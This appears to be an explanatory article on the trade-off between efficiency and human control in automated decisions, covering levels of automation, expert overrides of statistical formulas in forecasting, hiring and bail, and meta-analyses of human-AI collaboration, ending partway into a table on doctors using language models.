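# Efficiency and human control: whether automated optimisation outperforms systems with a human in the loop

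## What does it mean to trade human control for efficiency?

Automated decision systems use information about a case to take an action, such as approving a loan, braking a car or flagging a scan for a radiologist. Many can run with or without a person in charge of each action. The usual argument for removing the person is efficiency, since people are slow and expensive and make mistakes, while those who want to keep the person usually argue that somebody should be able to stop the system when it goes wrong. Engineers have long disputed whether organisations must trade off efficiency against human control, and by how much, and the same dispute now arises in medicine, business, driving and software.

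A lender that receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month might use a statistical model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. The lender could have a loan officer read the model's recommendation on every application and decide whether to grant the loan. This is called having a human in the loop, which means a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the model would pay out loans by itself while an officer monitored the approvals and stepped in when one looked wrong. Under full automation, nobody would review individual cases, although managers would still choose the model's objective and how large a loan it could grant.

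The model's objective is the quantity that its designers built it to maximise or minimise. The lender presumably cares about profit over the whole life of its loans, which it cannot observe for years. So the designers might have the model minimise the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first twelve months. This is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. A model can do well on the proxy and still fail at the goal, for example by refusing nearly everyone, which keeps early missed payments very low but leaves the lender with few loans to profit from.

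A person overrides the system by replacing its decision with their own, for example when the officer approves somebody the model refused or blocks somebody it accepted. Overrides matter to the comparison because an officer who reads every recommendation and never overrides one produces the same decisions as full automation, only later and at greater cost.

Even under a strict definition, "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. *Human-in-the-Loop or AI-in-the-Loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems with that label are really AI-in-the-loop, because a person runs the process and the model supports them. A loan officer who interviews the applicant and consults a score is running the process, but one who clicks "approve" on a queue of finished recommendations is not. The paper also makes the fair criticism that evaluations focus on the model's performance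 and neglect the expert's part. For example, the accuracy of a lender's score doesn't show how accurate its officers are when they use it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long used finer divisions than these three. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale that later writers applied far more widely. The table below paraphrases the scale and groups its levels by the three arrangements.

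| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Human in the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Human in the loop |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Human in the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Human in the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Human on the loop |
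| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Human on the loop, if the person can still step in |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | Usually full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its own rules call for it | Usually full automation |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Full automation |

The important step is from level 5 to level 6, because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the loan officer is off sick, a system at level 5 holds the loan, while a system at level 6 pays it out. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes a shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) with the same change. At its top three levels, the person must agree before the system acts, can only veto the action, or has no role.

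Instead of placing a whole decision on a single scale of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided it into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the lender, these are pulling the credit record and bank statements, estimating the chance of repayment, deciding yes or no, and transferring the money. A lender could fully automate everything except the choice and leave that to an officer, which would save most of the clerical labour and still keep a human in the loop.

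Which function a designer automates can matter more than the total amount of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a dynamic control task in which performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. When the system chose among the options, operators had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but joint performance improved only slightly.

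It is doubtful how far such results apply outside the laboratory. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail there. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. The levels are useful for describing an arrangement precisely, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well it will perform.

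### What "efficiency" measures

Someone who calls the automated lender more efficient could mean at least five things. The first is accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right. An accuracy figure counts two kinds of error together, refusing a person who would have repaid and lending to one who won't. The lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figures mostly describe the loans it made. The second is speed, or latency, which is the time between when a decision is needed and when it takes effect. The third is volume, the number of decisions the system gets through. Volume can be high even when speed is low, since a hundred officers who each take two days over a file can clear a great many files while every applicant still waits two days. The fourth is cost, which covers the officers' time and building and maintaining the model. The fifth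 is how well the system avoids rare severe failures, which can outweigh everything else when they happen.

The next table uses invented figures to compare full automation with an officer approving each case, both at 10,000 applications a month.

| Measure | Officer approves each case | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per month | 800 | 600 |
| Time to an answer | 2 days | 1 second |
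| Processing cost per application | $30 | $2 |
| Chance per year of a failure costing $80 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Full automation is more accurate, faster and cheaper than human review, but it can fail severely. In lending, for example, a corrupted data feed might make the model approve thousands of hopeless loans before anyone notices, whereas an officer reading the files would probably have stopped after a few dozen.

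Suppose a wrong decision costs $1,000 on average, leaving aside the value of speed. Over a year of 120,000 applications, full automation saves 120,000 × $28 = $3.36 million in processing and 2,400 × $1,000 = $2.4 million in errors, for a total of $5.76 million. But its extra risk of disaster has an expected cost of (0.10 − 0.01) × $80 million = $7.2 million, which makes it $1.44 million a year worse on average. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10, the extra risk would cost $3.2 million and full automation would be $2.56 million better.

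Whether automation is better for the lender depends on its failure rate, which is the number the lender is least able to estimate. With a failure rate of 1 in 10 per year, the chance of seeing no failure in a three-year trial is 0.9³, about 73 per cent. Most lenders who ran that trial would conclude, from accurate records, that automation was better on every measure they had recorded. A claim that one arrangement outperforms another therefore can't be checked unless the measure, comparison and time span are specified.

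Experiments are still needed to determine whether real models make fewer errors than real officers, and whether an officer and a model together outperform the better of the two. The answers in the table are assumptions.

### The frontier and Shneiderman's objection

Control "trades off" against efficiency when a designer can get more of one only by accepting less of the other. Suppose each design *d* that the lender could build has a score for control, *c(d)*, and a score for efficiency, *e(d)*. A design lies on the frontier if no other feasible design is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on one. The trade-off holds between designs on the frontier. If a design is below the frontier, the designer can raise at least one score without lowering the other.

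Control can be measured here as the share of loans that an officer examines before the money goes out, and efficiency as the speed of an answer. Officers working from paper files examine every loan and take two days. If software assembles the files, they still examine every loan but take perhaps six hours. The paper system was below the frontier, so replacing it did not reduce control. Cutting the time from six hours to one second does reduce control, because no officer can read a file in a second. With five measures of efficiency, the frontier is a surface with many dimensions, but the same reasoning applies.

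In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers wrongly assume they must trade human control for automation. In his view, the ten levels taught them to place every system on a single line between the two. He treats control and automation as separate axes and argues that the best designs for complex, poorly understood tasks are high on both. He gives the example of a phone camera, which sets aperture and focus and corrects for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture, taps to move the focus and edits the result. He also cites a lift, whose software coordinates several cars and prevents the doors from opening between floors, while the passenger decides where to go.

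Shneiderman also says that the four-function model leaves full automation as the underlying goal. That seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who offered the model as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, and who warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing it. Their model already departs from a single scale of automation, since it lets the level vary separately for each function.

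His main point holds despite that quibble, and newer work repeats it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the two axes to distinguish two failures that a single scale conflates: over-automation, with too little human control, and over-control, with too little automation. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. He counts machines that let people make deadly mistakes as excessive human control. To prevent such mistakes, jet engines have interlocks that block reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

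High human control and high automation coexist when people and machines control different decisions. Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that gives hospital patients pain relief. The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more. An interlock blocks repeat doses for typically six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. In the most advanced version, software also chooses the size of the dose. The patient controls when to ask, but the pump is safe because the patient does not control the cap. For any one decision, such as whether to release a dose now, either a person or a machine has final control.

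When a system must act before a person can respond, treating automation and human control as separate axes does not remove the trade-off between them. Shneiderman concedes this for airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which he places at high automation and low human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds trading algorithms, which can destabilise a market before any trader reacts, making the trader's authority meaningless. People can control such systems only by setting their limits beforehand or changing them afterwards.

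Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Real-time oversight means halting or correcting single outputs. Systemic oversight means watching results in aggregate and retraining or redesigning the system, and compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. The fully automated lender has no real-time oversight, but it could have plenty of the other two, for example through analysts who check repayment rates every week and a compliance officer who can order changes to the model. Whether its human control is "high" depends on whether control means the power to change the lending rules or the power to stop a particular loan. Shneiderman admits that the field still needs objective measures of control, and until it has them a designer can easily claim that a system belongs in the top corner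 of the diagram.

So his objection can be right and the trade-off can still be real. Plenty of systems are badly designed, and better software and interfaces will make them more efficient without any loss of control. Once a system can't become more efficient at a given decision without reducing human control, someone has to choose between the two.

### Wiener's warning about speed

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that machines must remain subject to their makers, who can interfere at any moment. He argued that people could lose control of a machine that was faster than they were, even if it was no more intelligent. People might eventually understand everything the machine had done, but if they understood it only after the machine had finished, their criticism would come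 too late to matter. Wiener pointed to draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

An off switch does not solve this problem, because a person also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Gaube and colleagues set much the same condition for oversight today. An overseer must be able to recognise when action is necessary and have the power to take it. An organisation that gives people the responsibility without the power creates an illusion of control.

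Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. People then exercise control almost entirely through their choice of objective. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which is a proxy objective. Its owner could go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

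Everything in that factory happens slowly enough for a person to follow. The owner had half a year to act but lacked the information. The lender faces the same problem, since most loans that go bad do so months after the money has gone out. An officer on the loop could have an hour to stop each payment and still see no sign that the model had started approving the wrong people.

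## Do people improve on a formula when they can overrule it?

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which trained people and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a student would do well at college or a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the people in all but one study.

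*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls a prediction "clinical" if a person reaches it by informal thought, perhaps after talking to colleagues, and "mechanical" if a fixed procedure such as an equation produces it. Meehl's distinction depends on how the facts are combined, regardless of who gathers them. A loan officer's rating of an applicant's honesty could go into a mechanical prediction, as long as an equation determines how much the rating counts.

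By the 1990s, 136 studies of human health and behaviour had tested both clinical and mechanical prediction on the same outcome. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many separate studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were close to ties. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also reports a modest advantage for statistical methods.

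The formulas are more accurate overall, but not by a large margin. A formula that only matches a clinician's accuracy is still more efficient, because it is much cheaper to run. But most of these studies compare a person working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show what happens when the person sees the formula's answer and can change it.

### Why simple formulas do well

A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. People are good at collecting information, but they tend to weigh it differently from one case to the next. A loan officer might refuse an application on a busy Monday and approve an identical one on Friday, and at least one of those decisions must be wrong.

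In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgements, and the equations predicted the true diagnoses better than most of the clinicians they imitated. The equations contained no medical knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage came from applying each clinician's usual policy consistently. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even equations that gave equal weight to a few sensible predictors often beat expert judgement.

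Extra information can also make people's predictions worse. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively badly when they had interview material, presumably because a vivid conversation can distract them from duller facts that predict better.

### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so a colleague who knows that the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The equivalent for the lender is an applicant with a spotless record who tells the loan officer that his employer closed down yesterday.

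Nobody disputes this. The main question is how often people are right when they think they have spotted a broken leg. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost conclusive, but most reasons for overriding a formula, such as a good feeling about a candidate, are neither. Meehl thought clinicians should overrule the formula very seldom.

A little algebra shows how good an override has to be. Let ε be the formula's error, meaning its forecast minus the true value, and let η be the change that a person makes to the forecast. The new error is ε + η. Leaving aside any constant bias, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, write its variance as

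var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

var(η) is the noise that the person adds, and it is positive if the person changes anything. The covariance is negative when the person tends to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. The changes reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η). If the formula's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the person's changes have a standard deviation of 6, the correlation between them must be below −0.3. Random changes have a correlation of zero with the formula's errors, so they always increase the variance. Changes based on real private information can also increase it if the information is weak and the changes are large.

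### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods routinely produce this sort of data. Software extrapolates past sales, and planners meet to adjust the forecasts for things like promotions. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, along with the actual sales. The manufacturers forecast one month ahead and the retailer one week ahead. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts. The retailer's planners, who had far more forecasts to get through, changed 8 per cent in one product group and 14 per cent in the other.

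The table gives the average percentage error for the forecasts that planners changed, excluding the most extreme values. The "no change" column shows the error from assuming that sales would equal the previous period's.

| Forecasts that planners changed | No change from last period | Software | After the planners' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
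| Retailer, raised | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Planners usually had a good reason for lowering a forecast, and at the manufacturers these reductions cut the error by more than 40 per cent, but raising forecasts made the average error worse. The manufacturers' median error on raised forecasts still fell slightly, from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, so a minority of very bad increases did most of the harm. About a third of the manufacturers' increases were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the poor increases to optimism, which the sales and marketing staff at the meetings probably encouraged.

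The comparison that makes the retailer's results look so poor is partly unfair. Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is more than expected sales. The planners had never written this definition down, so a colleague could easily have mistaken the figure for a sales forecast. The retailer's software was also poor. Lowering its forecasts made them much more accurate, but still less accurate than assuming no change, so part of the apparent human skill there came from correcting a bad formula.

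Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did slight harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have reliable information.

Across the three manufacturers, the planners' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin say that banning upward changes would have increased this reduction to more than 20 points, but that figure seems to average over only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts they raised or lowered, the reduction would be about 9 points, still more than double what they achieved.

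Newer evidence is no more favourable to human adjustment. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Forecasters showed little sign of using relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Performance improved when a statistical formula made the final change, correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias.

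### Stock and prices

Companies care more about profit than about forecast accuracy, which is only a proxy for it. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, measured profit directly at a car-parts retailer. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a retailer of this kind that supplies nearly half a million parts but has room for only about 25,000 in an average store. At the retailer in the experiment, a software tool recommended which parts to stock, and the company's merchants could override it. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15 per cent of stores and the merchants in the rest.

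The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. The gains on growing products are clear in all of the study's robustness checks, while the overall loss is only weakly statistically significant in several of them. The split makes sense because the tool has only a short sales history for a new part, and a merchant may know something about the cars that will need it.

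Five years later, an experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele at a spare-parts chain gave the opposite average result. For some products but not others, merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Profits were 4.92 per cent higher on the products whose forecasts they could change.

The merchants' changes comfortably passed the algebraic test. The changes themselves added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast error, but their covariance with the software's errors was −2,065, which counts twice, so the variance fell by about 1,768 overall. The changes cut the mean squared error for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35 on the study's scaled measure, but barely affected it for established products.

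The profits were just as uneven. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the 17,476 products by gross margin, meaning a product's total margin over the year before the experiment, and split them into ten groups. Overrides on the top tenth produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and those on the top fifth produced 97 per cent. Three of the lower groups did worse with the merchants' changes, though the evidence for one is weak. The researchers extrapolated that allowing overrides only on the 30 per cent of products where they helped most would have earned slightly more than allowing them everywhere. The merchants did not make this selection themselves. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82 per cent of the high-margin ones and 79 per cent of the low-margin ones.

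Overrides may have lost money in one experiment and made it in the other because people intervened at different points. In the earlier experiment the merchants replaced the tool's final decision, while in the later one they supplied a better number and the algorithm still worked out what to stock. That fits Meehl's view that people are better at noticing facts than at combining them. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments covered different products and neither tested the two kinds of override side by side.

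Store managers who control the final order can misuse that control. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic restocking, reports that managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't.

Overrides in pricing have similarly mixed results. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices while managers monitor them and step in, an arrangement called human-on-the-loop. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there and found that some interventions improved commercial results and others harmed them. They could also predict which interventions would help and which would harm, so a firm could in principle block the harmful ones and keep the rest.

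Averages like these can miss the cases where human oversight helps most. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a textbook whose price reached $23 million because software set it by tracking competitors, and an error that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices would have stopped them. An experiment that happens to contain no such failure, like the lender's three-year trial, makes automation look better than it is.

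### Hiring

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The study's main measure was how long workers stayed, which matters to firms with high turnover.

The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with locations that did not have it yet. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* estimated that the test increased workers' tenure by about 15 per cent. Managers with the test still chose whom to hire, so the figure shows that they did better than managers without it.

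The researchers counted how often each manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers who did this more often ended up with workers who left sooner, even compared with managers whose applicants had similar scores. If managers were mostly catching relevant facts that the formula had missed, the ones who made more exceptions should have got better workers. The researchers also checked output per hour in the firms that recorded it, and concluded that managers were unlikely to be trading shorter tenure for higher productivity.

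NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the working paper, presents this as evidence that test scores identify workers who will stay longer better than managers' discretion does. The study's design doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the researchers did not assign overrides at random. They compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, and a manager who rarely makes exceptions may still make very good ones.

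### Bail and the selective labels problem

Hiring data also don't show how long rejected applicants would have stayed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision being studied determines which outcomes anyone can observe. It is worst in bail cases, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. If the judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court after being released.

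The problem matters because judges see defendants in court as well as reading their files. If judges used only the facts in the file, a researcher could estimate the risk of jailed defendants from released defendants with similar records. But suppose two young men have the same record, and the judge jails the one who announces that he is leaving town. A model that learns only from the released man will underestimate the jailed man's risk, and a simulation that "releases" them both will look better than it should.

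Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using data on about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict who would fail to appear in court, which was the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

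For the main comparison, the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though they see similar defendants because the courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, so they can have the model jail the 10 riskiest and still know the outcome for each of the remaining 80. If fewer of these fail to appear than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen the additional people to jail better than the strict judge did, which is what the researchers found.

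This method can test a model that jails more people than a lenient judge, but not one that frees people whom the judges jailed. For those people, the researchers had to assume outcomes based on similar defendants who were released. Their best-known estimates come from simulations that include such assumptions, and show up to 24.7 per cent fewer failures with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail with no more failures. When they repeated the simulations assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than their records implied, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

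Some doubt remains because the comparison of judges assumes that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants and are about equally good at assessing them in court. The judges may also have cared about things the model did not predict, such as violence or the effect of jail on a family, and an accurate model can still lead to bad decisions if it predicts the wrong outcome. The study also compared judges alone with a model alone, in a simulation, so it does not show what judges would do with the model's advice.

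In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Whether to allow overrides may therefore depend on who is making them, but a court could not identify the better judges without first solving the selective labels problem.

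### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to stake their pay on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed them. They seemed to forgive their own errors more readily than the model's.

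This reluctance is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. People who supervise automated systems can also show automation bias, accepting recommendations without enough checking. Aversion seems strongest after someone has seen the formula fail, as anyone who works with one eventually will.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' scores on a maths test. About a third chose to use a model's forecasts when they couldn't change them, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, about as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 points as when they could adjust them by 10. The forecasts also improved, because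 more people relied on the model and could not stray far from it. However, the stakes were small and the participants were new to the task, so experienced professionals such as loan officers might not accept a 2-point limit.

A tight cap on adjustments forbids the override that Meehl defended. An officer who learns that an applicant's employer has closed needs to lower the estimated chance of repayment by a lot, and in Fildes and Goodwin's data the large changes were the useful ones. The lender could instead let officers make small adjustments freely, ask for a written reason for anything bigger, and later check which reasons proved correct. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every change. In their survey of forecasters, 69 per cent of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively.

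## Is an AI system more accurate alone or with a person checking it?

Since about 2020, researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people classify images, diagnose patients or write text with an AI system's help. The most useful experiments record separate scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

A human and an AI working together achieve augmentation if they do better than the human alone, and synergy if they do better than whichever of the two is better alone. Suppose a lender's officers judge 80 per cent of applications correctly, its model judges 88 per cent correctly, and officers who see the model's recommendation judge 85 per cent correctly. This is augmentation without synergy. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the model makes officers more accurate, but the lender would make fewer mistakes if it used the model alone.

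Experiments score performance on different scales, so researchers convert the results to Hedges' g before pooling them. This is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ is the average score of people working with the AI, and M₂ is the average it is compared with. For augmentation, M₂ is the average of people working alone. For synergy, it is that average or the AI's own, whichever is higher. The standard deviation pooled across the two groups is s, and the total number of participants is N. If 20 people with AI average 80 points, 20 people without it average 74, and s is 10, then g is 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would then score higher than about 72 per cent of the people without it.

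### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 370 effects. On average, people did much better with AI than without it (augmentation of 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but the pair did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (synergy of −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

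The average for synergy combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54.

Two of the tasks in the data show the pattern clearly, because the researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent, barely better than chance. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent.

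The participants judging hotel reviews had plenty of room to improve on the AI. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 0.27 × 0.45, or about 12 per cent, of the reviews, and on 0.27 × 0.19, or about 5 per cent, of the birds. A person who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgement would therefore score about 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds, in each case about 15 points above the more accurate of the two alone. People achieved most of this gain on the birds but none of it on the reviews.

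Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible but unproven, since the bird and hotel review tasks differ in many other ways. A later section on deferral gives the exact condition under which a person's involvement helps.

Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the average for creative tasks, based on only 34 effects, was not significantly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

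In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the evidence is about humans in the loop and has little bearing on humans on the loop. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields like radiology, keeping people involved could still make sense if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average.

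Most of those experiments predate widespread use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative models, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, so the earlier pattern held.

The synergy figure is based on only 171 of the project's 1,955 effects (9 per cent), because the rest come from experiments that did not also test the AI alone. Those 171 effects come from 54 experiments, which may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. When the researchers dropped eight outlying experiments, synergy shrank to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative. The project also includes only peer-reviewed work, which is slow to appear, so many of its experiments presumably tested models weaker than current ones.

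AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. They also had a second agent, built on another company's model, audit random samples. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of the decisions about which full papers to include, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. These results are encouraging, but two models can make the same mistake, and auditing the papers the agents found cannot reveal the ones they missed.

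### Experiments that never tell people the answer

The negative average may partly reflect how researchers design their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical participant attended one session, had no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition that gave participants this feedback. Without it, a participant can't learn, for example, that the AI is reliable on long reviews but unreliable on short ones.

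Berger and colleagues then compared the effects with and without feedback.

| What participants received | Number of effects | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

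The last two rows cover only the experiments in which the AI explained its answers. They suggest that an explanation helps when people can check whether the AI's explanations go with correct answers, and otherwise makes a wrong answer more convincing. But the intervals for both positive estimates include zero, and one estimate is based on only 24 effects. None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues make this point and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

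They also looked at three studies that had published case-by-case results. Over time, participants sided more often with an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them informative signals about when to do so.

If the critique is right, companies could get more from their staff by telling them how past decisions turned out. But in many jobs, including the loan officer's, people can't find this out quickly or completely, so an experiment without feedback is fairly realistic for those jobs.

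### Doctors and language models

Medicine is a good place to look for synergy because the people checking the AI are highly trained. A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues is the best-known early test with a large language model. Doctors who could use the model did not diagnose written cases significantly better than doctors who had only the usual reference works, and they did significantly worse than the model alone. The model's median score was 92 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors without it. The researchers thought the doctors might not have known how to prompt the model well, and about a third had never used generative AI.

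In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better-designed collaboration would help. They gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six of the same written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had prompted to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's, list the disagreements and criticise both. Twenty-seven of the doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and the other 43 wrote down their own answers before seeing it.

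Doctors scored 75 per cent without the AI, 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The trial's abstract gives 90 per cent, which seems to be the median. The table sets these results beside those for the hotel reviews and the birds, and gives augmentation and synergy in percentage points.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
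|---|---|---|---|---|---|
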